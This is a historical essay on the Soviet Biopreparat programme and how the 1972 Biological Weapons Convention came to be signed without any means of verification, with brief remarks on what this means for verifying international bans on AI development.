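# Biopreparat and the Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, with lessons for bans on AI development

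## What did the Biological Weapons Convention forbid, and what was Biopreparat?

Biopreparat was a nominally civilian Soviet biotechnology organisation that ran a large part of the country's secret biological weapons programme from the 1970s until the Soviet Union broke up. The Soviet government had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids such weapons. The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it gave its members no means of checking on one another. Western governments had suspicions for years, but they got an inside account only in 1989, when the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes defected to Britain. Anyone who wants to ban some kind of AI development faces the same problem of explaining how governments would know that others were complying.

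### From the Geneva Protocol to the Convention

A biological weapon uses a living organism, or infective material from one, to cause disease or death in people, animals or plants. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) adopts a definition in which the agent causes harm by multiplying inside the victim. Toxins, the poisons that some organisms make, do not multiply, but the Convention covers them too. Biological weapons are suited to covert use because their effects can take days or weeks to appear and an attack may go unnoticed at first. Governments have also tended to develop them in secret, and some admitted their programmes only after ending them.

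States first restricted biological weapons in 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade. France proposed a ban on poison gas and Poland suggested adding bacteriological weapons, as Rissanen recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol bans using these weapons in war but not making, stockpiling or transferring them, and it has no provision for verification. Some states joined on condition that the Protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, so for them it was only a promise not to use the weapons first.

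The Soviet Union joined on those terms in 1928. Ten years later its defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that the country was "fully prepared" to respond in kind to an attack with gas or bacteria. Owning such weapons broke no rule, but according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Kremlin considered the speech a gross indiscretion because it wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had them.

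The Convention made possession itself illegal. Of its fifteen articles, four matter most for the Soviet case.

In Article I, as reproduced in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*, the parties undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or ..." any biological agent or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) The same undertaking covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Article I does not list forbidden organisms or set a threshold quantity. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine but not to make a bomb, and it is unclear how sharp a line this can draw. The article's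 prohibitions start at development and do not mention research. They do not mention use either, though the parties declared at a 1996 review conference that use would violate the Convention.

The Convention bans what is usually called offensive work, meaning work intended to produce weapons, and allows defensive work, such as developing vaccines, treatments and methods of detection. Much of the equipment and knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. Both kinds of work could go on at one institute. The Soviet army's institute at Kirov was for a time the lead agency for all Soviet research on biological warfare, and its scientists also developed a livestock vaccine. By Zilinskas's figures, the vaccine helped cut anthrax deaths among Soviet farm animals from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960.

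Article II required each party to destroy its stocks, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the Convention's entry into force, which meant by late December 1975. Each government judged its own compliance. In the United States, the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to the President in January 1976 that they had complied. Foreign officials had no right to inspect sites in either the United States or the Soviet Union.

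Article V requires the parties to consult one another and cooperate when a problem arises. It set out no procedure for this, and the parties did not agree until 1986 that they should promptly hold a consultative meeting when a party asked for one. Cuba asked for a meeting in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. Both governments presented evidence, and twelve parties then sent in their views. Nine of them found that the information did not support the charge, while China and Vietnam thought it was impossible to reach a definite conclusion.

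Article VI allows a party to lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council, and obliges all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Council and could veto an investigation of itself. No government ever brought an Article VI complaint against it. Russia was the first to use the article, in 2022, with allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

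### What the Convention lacks

The Convention provides for no verification, which means agreed methods of checking whether other parties to a treaty comply, such as inspections or observation flights. It also has no organisation that could employ inspectors, only a small support unit that helps run meetings, and it sets no penalty for a state that breaks it. Grunden and Tuovinen note that no biological weapons treaty yet has mandatory verification, and that the existing ones depend largely on trust.

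The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, though writers on AI sometimes suggest otherwise. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI hosted with a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, lists it beside the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and credits all three with "mechanisms for third-party verification". That is right for chemical and nuclear weapons, where standing international agencies send inspectors into declared plants. A reader who believes it of biological weapons too will mistake the Soviet violation for a case in which a state outwitted inspectors.

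The parties did agree in 1986 on a set of confidence-building measures, in the form of yearly declarations, and extended them in 1991. Governments are asked to report high-risk laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and any past offensive or defensive programmes. Nobody checks the declarations, so a state can leave out a hidden programme. Rissanen reports that by March 1991 only a third of the parties had submitted any information.

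Efforts to strengthen the Convention continue. By August 2026, negotiators in Geneva had agreed on most of the wording about what future discussions of verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They were still some way from agreeing on verification itself, with one last session to come in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, told the August meeting that the Convention still lacked a solid institutional framework and warned that the whole process might implode without agreement.

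### The Soviet programme, 1928 to 1992

The Soviet programme was more than forty years old when the Convention opened for signature. In 1928 the Revolutionary Military Council, which oversaw the armed forces, secretly ordered offensive and defensive work, and the two continued side by side, often in the same institutes. During the Second World War, protection against natural epidemics seems to have come first. Offensive work grew after 1945, when Soviet troops captured scientists from Japan's biological warfare unit in Manchuria and Moscow learned of the joint American, British and Canadian effort. By the late 1960s it had stalled. Soviet biology had not recovered from the decades in which Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by Stalin, had suppressed genetics, and most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked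 for Biopreparat, claimed that the military command considered closing the programme down.

The Soviet Union instead expanded its biological weapons programme. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the leadership decided to rebuild it around the new techniques of genetic engineering. According to Zilinskas, a top-secret edict in 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A new section of the General Staff, the 15th Directorate, took charge of the programme. Biopreparat reported to the directorate but was presented as part of the civilian biotechnology industry, while the Ministry of Defence kept its own institutes. Another edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. The programme continued for some months after the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had violated the Convention and ordered an end to it, but the Ministry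 of Defence kept its institutes open and their work secret.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1925 | States sign the Geneva Protocol, which bans use in war |
| 1928 | A secret decree starts the Soviet programme |
| November 1969 | President Nixon ends the American offensive programme |
| 1971 | A top-secret edict orders the creation of Biopreparat |
| April 1972 | The Convention opens for signature and the Soviet Union signs |
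| March 1975 | The Convention comes into force |
| 1979 | Anthrax spores escape from a military plant in Sverdlovsk |
| October 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director, defects to Britain |
| May 1990 | The American and British ambassadors deliver a joint démarche, or formal protest, in Moscow |
| January 1991 | American and British experts make their first visits to Soviet sites |
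| 1992 | Yeltsin admits the violation; in September Russia promises the United States and Britain access to its facilities |

Some of these dates are uncertain. A later director of one of the participating institutes gave 1973 as the year of the first governing decree, and the journalist David Hoffman dates the start of Biopreparat's build-up to the mid-1970s. Zilinskas places Pasechnik's defection in March 1989, but Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, places it in late October, which fits better with Soviet papers from that December, when officials were expecting awkward questions.

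### How the programme is known

Most of the evidence comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. Pasechnik was the first to defect. Ken Alibek, a senior manager, published a memoir in 1999, and Domaradskij published one in 2003. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas then spent about a decade on the fullest account, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012), interviewing about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, notes that they learned far more from interviews than from declassified records. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged American intelligence reports from the 1970s to be meagre and often of doubtful value. Zilinskas's later paper draws largely on the same book, so it does not independently confirm the book's findings. For the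 years before 1941, historians rely partly on what Soviet prisoners of war told German intelligence officers, some of which turned out to be false.

Few documents from inside the Soviet government are available. The main exception is the collection of Vitaly Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009) describes how he kept copies of official papers along with his own notes. The Hoover Institution's *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* fill twenty boxes at Stanford University, and much of the material is about nuclear weapons and arms control talks. Hoffman published translations of eight of the documents on biological weapons, so Zilinskas's statement that all contemporary documents on the offensive programme remain classified is slightly too strong. The eight papers date from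 December 1989 to August 1990 and concern what to tell the West rather than why the programme existed. They also need careful reading. Hoffman finds one of them, a memorandum to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev from the Politburo member responsible for military industry, so selective that he concludes Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the world.

The Ministry of Defence's archives and its three biological institutes remain closed to outsiders. Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old offensive programme, and the government now officially denies that there was one. None of the military officers who ran it has spoken or written about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

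This leaves a lopsided record, because Biopreparat's own managers did not know why the state wanted what they were making. The Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff made the main decisions, and even senior Biopreparat staff were not cleared to hear about them. The programme was more highly classified than nuclear weapons. The scientists picked up most of what they knew about military plans from army colleagues, on the job or while relaxing afterwards. Pasechnik described a memorandum that had urged the leadership to apply the new biology to weapons, but he had never read it and had heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

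Secrecy within the military was almost as tight. Between 1990 and 1993, an American team preparing a two-volume study interviewed former Soviet planners and analysts about strategy. Zilinskas found that the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the study. So the testimony is strongest on what particular institutes did and who worked there, and it contains little about the program's purpose. After some 900 pages, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not settle why the Soviet leadership wanted the weapons or against whom it meant to use them.

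## Why was the ban signed without any means of checking it?

The British officials who first proposed the ban in 1968 assumed that nobody could fully verify it. The American government objected to a treaty on those terms until it gave up its own biological weapons in 1969. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to negotiate on biological weapons alone, neither its draft nor the British one provided for inspections. The remaining dispute was over who would investigate a complaint.

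### The British proposal

Most governments in the 1960s treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, as the Geneva Protocol had done. *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* (Zanders, 2018), a history of the negotiations, traces the idea of separating them to a meeting of British and American arms control officials in October 1967. A chemical ban looked unachievable. American forces were using tear gas in Vietnam, and the United States did not accept that this was chemical warfare. Egypt was using gas in Yemen, where the Soviet Union backed the same side. The Soviet Union also opposed the intrusive inspections that a chemical ban would need.

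On 6 August 1968 Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, presented a four-page working paper to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating body in Geneva. Its premise was that strict verification was impossible, since any ban had to leave room for legitimate research and industry. Britain suggested instead that a body of experts under the UN should investigate whenever one party credibly accused another of an attack or any other breach, including secret production. All parties would have to cooperate. British officials had considered the World Health Organization for some of this work, but the health minister advised that the WHO's constitution did not allow it. He also wanted to keep the Vietnam War off the agenda of WHO conferences.

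Several senior British officials were unhappy about the lack of verification. The United States objected more strongly and warned Britain that it would feel obliged to attack any proposal for an unverified treaty. The working paper was a compromise, because the Americans could tolerate a list of ideas for study. Britain told them that domestic concern would oblige it to submit a full draft the next year anyway.

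Mulley did so on 10 July 1969. The committee, which renamed itself the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1969) that August, printed the text with its yearly report. Article I banned the use of biological weapons in any circumstances. Article II banned producing or acquiring them, as well as "research aimed at production", and gave each party three months to destroy its stocks. Under Article III, a state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could go straight to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. A state that only suspected another of making weapons had to complain to the Security Council, which could then ask the Secretary-General to investigate.

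Britain attached a draft Security Council resolution that gave the Secretary-General a standing instruction to investigate reported attacks, so that no permanent member could later veto an inquiry. The provision for suspected production was weaker. Mulley explained that those investigations could not be automatic, because a government under suspicion might well object to investigators, whereas the victim of an attack would cooperate fully with them. The 1968 paper had made no such distinction. Britain had therefore weakened the provision that mattered most against a hidden programme well before the Soviet Union began to negotiate seriously. That same month a member of Parliament asked whether investigators might act before anyone complained. According to Hansard (1969), the record of parliamentary debates, Mulley replied that it was extremely difficult to see how they could.

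The British draft provided for no routine inspections and no inspectorate. It gave the UN Secretary-General a role in investigating certain alleged breaches, and his representatives were the only outsiders who might have visited a suspect site, after a complaint. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, describes the loss of this role. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his testimony to the US Congress, stated instead that American and Soviet negotiators deleted the draft's provisions for on-site verification. This implies that the two superpowers gave up a means of finding the Soviet programme, but neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification, as Kissinger told Nixon in the spring of 1971 in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

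### Nixon's renunciation

In April 1969, Melvin Laird, the American defense secretary, asked for a review of policy on chemical and biological warfare because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. The Vietnam War was adding to that criticism (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). One of the main critics, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, sent studies of the weapons' high risks and limited usefulness to Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who was by then Nixon's national security adviser. The president's science advisers recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological work and destroy its stocks.

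Kissinger took officials through the options on 30 October 1969. *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the National Security Council's minutes, shows that most of them saw little value in the weapons. Kissinger summarised the case against keeping lethal ones. A government would need time to detect a biological attack and deliver a counterattack, which would then take time to work. The United States also had nuclear weapons. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, doubted that commanders would choose biological weapons except in rare circumstances. The country also had little to give up, since it held no militarily significant quantities of lethal biological weapons, according to Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the meeting.

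Vannoy nevertheless wanted to keep a full capability. He thought biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians, and he warned that after a strict nuclear arms agreement, the Soviet Union might have a strong biological capability that the United States couldn't match. The Joint Chiefs lost the argument, but the Soviet Union began expanding its program within about two years.

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. Under *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States renounced all biological warfare, limited its biological program to defensive research, and endorsed the "principles and objectives" of the British draft. It kept its chemical weapons to deter others from using theirs and to retaliate if they did. Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970.

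Nixon's decision still allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where scientists needed it to work out defences, although a State Department official had told the October meeting that such work would be inconsistent with the British draft. Congressional hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had violated Nixon's ban by keeping a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Soviet officials suspected that the whole renunciation was a sham.

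For American diplomats, though, renouncing the weapons unilaterally would make an unverified treaty easier to accept. William Cargo of the State Department remarked in October that the verification issue would be "less acute" if the country limited itself to research and development. His colleague Richard Pedersen agreed that after a unilateral step the government could argue for the treaty by pointing to what the United States would gain from it. Kissinger thought this a good argument for the British draft. In 1968 such a treaty would have meant giving up weapons without knowing whether the Soviet Union had done the same. Once the United States had decided to give them up regardless, even a treaty that others might break looked like a gain.

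### From the Soviet draft to the final text

The talks in Geneva made little progress in 1970. Britain revised its draft in August to cover toxins, but the Soviet Union still insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, and many non-aligned governments agreed. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. In *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, written that day, Guhin supposed that Moscow was counting on the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon. The Soviet delegate, Roshchin, had hinted that the two were connected. This was an American official's guess, and it doesn't show whether Soviet leaders meant to comply with the treaty.

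Washington soon decided to negotiate from the Soviet draft, which had no article against using biological weapons. Roshchin argued that if states did not make or keep them, nobody could use them. The draft also gave the Secretary-General no part in investigations and allowed complaints only to the Security Council. Sims writes that American and Soviet negotiators "gutted" the British text between April and August. The result was much as he describes, but a good part of the damage came from Washington's decision to start from the Soviet draft.

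Britain tried to recover what it had lost. Lord Lothian, another Foreign Office minister, told the committee on 22 April that automatic investigation of reported attacks was the most important deterrent anyone had proposed, because with it no state could seriously hope to use the weapons undetected. But in the same speech he conceded that Britain would not make the Secretary-General's role an issue of principle.

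On 5 August the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical texts of the *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). Its provisions on consultation and complaints, as reproduced by the Office of the Historian, were already close to the final Articles V and VI. No other Western government would co-sponsor the draft. The Financial Times headline the next day was "UK refuses to sponsor germ war ban draft", as listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*.

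Seven weeks of bargaining followed. Ten delegations suggested stronger procedures for ensuring compliance, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971), but they obtained little. Egypt persuaded the sponsors to adopt the words "never in any circumstances" from the British draft. Article V gained a reference to consultation through the United Nations, and six governments, including Britain, secured an article on helping a party endangered by a violation. Canada and Morocco wanted parties to give notice once they had destroyed their stocks. The American and Soviet delegates called on parties to do this, but the treaty does not require it. Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands joined the sponsors of the revised text on 28 September.

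| Subject | British draft, July 1969 | American and Soviet drafts, 5 August 1971 | Final text, 28 September 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the weapons | Article I bans it | No ban; the preamble states the aim of excluding use | No ban; the preamble states the same aim |
| Research | Ban on research aimed at production | No mention | No mention |
| Complaint of an attack | Secretary-General investigates at the victim's request | Security Council | Security Council |
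| Complaint of secret production | Security Council | Security Council | Security Council |
| Time allowed for destroying stocks | Three months | A blank, for later agreement | Nine months |
| Routine inspections | None | None | None |

The clause on research would have been difficult to apply because so much of the work is dual-use. It was also awkward for the United States, which had just reserved the right to study offensive aspects of biological agents for defensive reasons. Soon after Nixon's renunciation, American officials listed biological research among the problems they wanted to clarify in the British draft. This may be why they let the clause be dropped, although Leitenberg and Sims do not give a reason.

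American officials had a simpler explanation for dropping the ban on use. Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on possession would achieve the same purpose. Many delegations in Geneva also feared that a second treaty on use would undermine the Geneva Protocol. The British government cared most about banning use. Joseph Godber, the minister responsible, told Parliament in November 1971 that Britain's major effort that year had been to get use covered. He called the outcome "the best available compromise in the circumstances" (Hansard 1971).

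Losing the Secretary-General's investigations made only a limited difference to the Soviet case. The Soviet Union violated the ban by developing and producing weapons, and the British draft, like the final convention, sent complaints about those activities to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Why Washington accepted the terms

Kissinger's memorandum of spring 1971 is the best evidence of American motives, since he wrote it for the president when the decision was being made. He explained that on-site verification could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". All the agencies therefore considered complaints "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". The lack of an alternative did not make complaints adequate. Kissinger thought they would be adequate because biological weapons had "questionable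 utility".

The words "to us" suggest that Soviet refusal to admit inspectors, the usual explanation, was not the only reason the ban lacked inspections. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive verification, and its earlier draft covering both chemical and biological weapons included no international checks. But American officials were also reluctant to have foreign inspectors in their own laboratories, and they do not seem to have tested the Soviet refusal by proposing inspections for biological weapons in 1971.

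The treatment of chemical weapons supports Kissinger's point about military value. The United States meant to keep its chemical weapons, and Zanders reports that Western governments wanted more complex and intrusive verification for a chemical ban and were prepared to take longer to negotiate it. They regarded a biological ban as largely unverifiable and so saw little reason to wait. Presumably they would have been less willing to accept an unverifiable ban on weapons that their generals wanted.

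The United States also stood to gain by binding other countries to a policy it had already adopted alone, as Kissinger told Nixon. The officials at the October 1969 meeting had all agreed that a state could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. On that view, a treaty could be worth having for its effect on smaller states, even if nobody could be sure that the Soviet Union was complying.

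The evidence that Nixon and Kissinger were clearing the way for nuclear talks is weaker. Sims believes that they wanted almost any biological treaty, quickly, so that they could concentrate on the last stage of SALT I, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that the two governments concluded in May 1972. This is an inference. Sims writes only that the negotiators "seem to have" acted for that reason, and Kissinger's memorandum does not mention SALT. Kissinger did hope for an agreed text in time for the UN General Assembly that autumn, with signature early in 1972. That timetable fits Sims's explanation, but it fits equally well if the government simply wanted an agreement to announce.

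### The veto

Several delegations in Geneva saw a problem with sending every complaint to the Security Council. Nigeria's delegate warned on 20 July 1971 that a permanent member might use its veto to delay or prevent an investigation. Nine days later the Dutch delegate proposed splitting the procedure in two. Experts or some other international body would first establish the facts, and only then could the complaining state take the findings to the Council for a political judgement. Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Sweden had already supported separating the two tasks, and Japan did so at the end of August. The American and Soviet drafters did not adopt the idea.

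The last attempt came in New York that autumn, when the draft went to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Alva Myrdal of Sweden led a group of neutral and non-aligned governments that wanted the Security Council to treat the first stage of a complaint, the fact-finding investigation, as a procedural matter. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so no permanent member could have blocked an investigation, though any of them could still have vetoed action on the findings. The permanent members claimed a broader veto. They relied on the chain-of-events argument, that the veto must apply from the start because an investigation may set off events that end in enforcement.

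Sims calls Myrdal's proposal mild and fully in accord with the Charter, but it was not adopted. Britain had once designed its own way around the veto for reported attacks, but it now opposed reopening the text, and Godber told Parliament that attempts to do so could jeopardise the treaty. The Assembly had added language to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and had sent a treaty on seabed weapons back to Geneva for more work in 1969. This time the governments that had proposed amendments withdrew them all, and on 16 December 1971 the Assembly commended the Geneva text unchanged.

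Myrdal's amendment would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to block an investigation quietly. Article VI requires parties to cooperate with investigations, so turning investigators away would itself have been a breach. But the amendment would not have secured them entry to a Soviet military institute, and a government would still have needed evidence to support a complaint. Under Article VI, a complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", and the Convention gave governments no means of collecting any.

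## Why did the Soviet Union break the ban as it signed it?

Soviet leaders approved a new and much larger biological weapons programme in about 1971, the year their diplomats settled the text of the Convention. In the fairly consistent accounts of former weapons scientists, biologists who wanted money for genetics persuaded the leadership that the new science had military uses, and the general in charge of the old programme supported them. These accounts explain who asked for the expansion better than they explain why the leaders agreed, and historians have found no record of the leaders' reasoning.

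Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of the programme to the very end of 1971. If he is right, the final text of the Convention already existed, and the leaders could see that it did not provide for inspections. The programme became illegal only when the Convention took effect in March 1975, and Leitenberg counts the violation from then.

### The old programme and the state of Soviet biology

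The stalled programme had few defenders by the late 1960s. Critics in the Ministry of Defence complained that it was not "solving problems". Zilinskas adds that the programme had no industrial patron, because none of the ministries that built Soviet weapons worked in modern biotechnology, and that the small group of officers who ran it probably carried little weight when the General Staff decided what forces to build.

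This picture of decline does not fit well with a top-secret decree that the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued on 17 August 1967. The decree concerned what they took to be an extensive and successful American chemical and biological programme, and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000), an article by a former American intelligence analyst, reports the decree, but Garthoff could not get the text and found only a reference to it in the index of the Central Committee's closed files. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff to support the view that the military was thinking of closing its programme, but an order to prepare for chemical and biological war suggests that the political leadership, at least, had not lost interest. Perhaps most of the resulting effort went into chemical weapons.

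Soviet biologists were badly placed to offer anything better. Stalin's purges of the late 1930s had sent scores of eminent biologists, and sometimes entire research teams, to prison or execution, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. Lysenko's followers kept senior posts after his fall in 1964, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Some good geneticists had survived because directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired them under false pretences. The Institute of Molecular Genetics, later a leading centre, grew out of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, which had built the Soviet atomic bomb. Biologists who had sheltered there knew that weapons work attracted money and protection.

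### Ovchinnikov's argument

Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who made the case to the leadership, was unusually well connected for a scientist of his age. Born in 1934, he joined the Communist Party at 28, when most of his colleagues thought Party work a waste of time, and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970. By the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that oversaw weapons development. These connections mattered because the Party controlled all scientific funding and senior appointments. According to the historian Nikolai Krementsov, quoted by Zilinskas, the fortunes of a whole discipline could depend on how well its spokesman got on with a powerful patron.

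Ovchinnikov had extensive contacts in the West and could see how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. In 1970 or early 1971 he is supposed to have sent the Central Committee the memorandum that Pasechnik later described at second hand. By that account, he modelled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons programme and asked for the same kind of long-term commitment and state resources. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably also warned that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to create new weapons.

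If so, Ovchinnikov's case rested on a prediction, because scientists published the first experiments that joined DNA from different sources only in 1972. Still, some Western biologists had similar worries. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote to Meselson around 1968 about the "frightening possibility" that somebody might come up with a good biological weapon. The Soviet programme to exploit recombinant DNA, as such combined DNA is called, had already begun by February 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for work with it. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them that it was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and then ruled the subject out of the discussion.

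A remark attributed to Ovchinnikov sums up the tactic. In 2005 Serguei Popov, a former Biopreparat scientist, quoted him as saying that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal, but the *Wall Street Journal* printed a version in 1984, with vaccines instead of drugs and a virus instead of the weapon, so the story was circulating well before the first Biopreparat defector reached the West.

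Some support comes from outside the circle of weapons scientists. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg met Ovchinnikov in Moscow in June 1985 and noted afterwards that Ovchinnikov claimed Brezhnev's personal backing for modernising Soviet biology, because of its value to medicine and agriculture. Ovchinnikov was unlikely to mention weapons to an American, so the note supports the claim that he had influence with Brezhnev, but not the account of what he told him. In 2013 Vadim Ivanov, the director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, told a Russian newspaper that Ovchinnikov had convinced the leadership that work on "biosecurity" was needed, and that joint decrees of the Party and government followed in 1973, 1981 and 1985. Ivanov meant this as praise and presented the work as protection against threats.

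Several scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons. He wanted political influence and money to distribute to the researchers he favoured. Carus (2014), a review of their book, accepts this part of their account, in which enterprising biologists used the military's interest to get funds for a field that politics had ruined.

### Smirnov, the General Staff and Brezhnev

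Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the military, where General Yefim Smirnov was already arguing for biological weapons. Smirnov was an army doctor who had run the Red Army's medical service during the Second World War and had then been minister of health. From the early 1950s he headed the General Staff section responsible for biological weapons, and then its successor, the 15th Directorate, until he retired in 1985. Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare". His colleagues had judged the programme by what it had produced so far. Genetic engineering gave him a better argument, that the next weapons would be different and the Americans might get them first.

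The decision could be made at this level because Brezhnev's Politburo left military matters to the military. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff planner, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that Brezhnev would tremble when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that he let the defence minister say what forces the country needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at a Soviet research institute, said much the same, and added that the General Staff also defined the threats those forces were to meet. The people who wanted new weapons therefore also supplied the justification for them, with essentially no political oversight.

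Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev's role was to let it be known that he favoured modern biotechnology. Soviet officials had a phrase for this, "there is an opinion", and when they heard it, they did what was necessary without asking questions. On this account, Brezhnev may never have examined the military case closely.

Zilinskas is not quite consistent about who decided. He argues that the Politburo probably delegated the military question to the General Staff, but in his conclusions he writes that the Politburo itself decided to expand the programme. The difference affects how deliberate the violation looks. If the Politburo merely approved the programme with little scrutiny, its members could have approved both it and the treaty in the same year without seriously comparing the two.

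That becomes harder to believe after 1972. Zilinskas cites two numbered orders that set up the 15th Directorate, a Ministry of Defence decree of 11 January 1973 and a Central Committee decision of 25 June 1973, both issued after the Soviet Union had signed the Convention. He also says the programme was exceptionally secret because it was about to become illegal. Someone senior had evidently noticed the conflict with the Convention, and the leadership went ahead anyway.

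### Zilinskas's six factors

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision. The kind of evidence varies, and for most of the factors it shows only that a condition existed, not that it influenced anyone.

| Factor | Evidence | What Zilinskas infers |
|---|---|---|
| The old programme gave advocates of a new one a base | Russian publications, wartime German reports and scientists' testimony about the old programme | That the advocates made use of it |
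| A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover | The industry operated openly; former staff describe Biopreparat's double role | That the availability of cover affected the decision |
| Leading biologists persuaded the Politburo | Near-consensus among the weapons scientists interviewed; Lederberg's note; Ivanov's published interview | What the biologists told Brezhnev |
| The military wanted any new technology that the West developed | Interviews with Soviet planners, none of which mention biology | That this applied to biology, and that nobody objected |
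| The balance of forces looked unfavourable | Interviews with planners; declassified CIA papers on the Chinese border crisis | That generals saw biological weapons as a remedy |
| The programme could probably be kept secret | It did stay largely hidden until 1989 | That the planners expected this in 1971 |

The biologists' lobbying is the best supported of these explanations, although most of the evidence for it comes from other biologists. The documents Zilinskas can cite are about the background, such as the CIA's reports on the Soviet Union's quarrel with China.

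Zilinskas's claim that nobody objected is hard to reconcile with his own account of officers who thought the weapons useless. Perhaps he means that their opposition faded once Smirnov could promise something new. The point about secrecy relies partly on hindsight. Soviet leaders had just seen the Convention's final text and had good reason to expect no inspections, but nobody has found a Soviet document that records this expectation.

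The General Staff's planners thought the United States was ahead in missile quality, in the command and control of nuclear forces, and at sea. They also worried about China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. None of this shows that anyone saw biological weapons as a solution. The closest a senior planner came to giving a motive was Danilevich's account of chemical weapons. He said the General Staff considered them secondary once it had nuclear weapons, but could not concede superiority in them to the United States, so it matched whatever the Americans had. If the generals reasoned the same way about biological weapons, their decision depended heavily on whether they believed the Americans had given theirs up.

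### Did Moscow believe that the Americans were cheating?

Every former Soviet weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked about it had attended KGB briefings on American biological weapons. The officers said that the United States was still developing them and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism.

The usual theory was that the Pentagon had closed its own laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and companies. This was false, but the old American programme had used both. According to a later US Army report to Congress, it had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 industrial firms. A Soviet analyst who knew about such contracts could easily imagine that they had continued.

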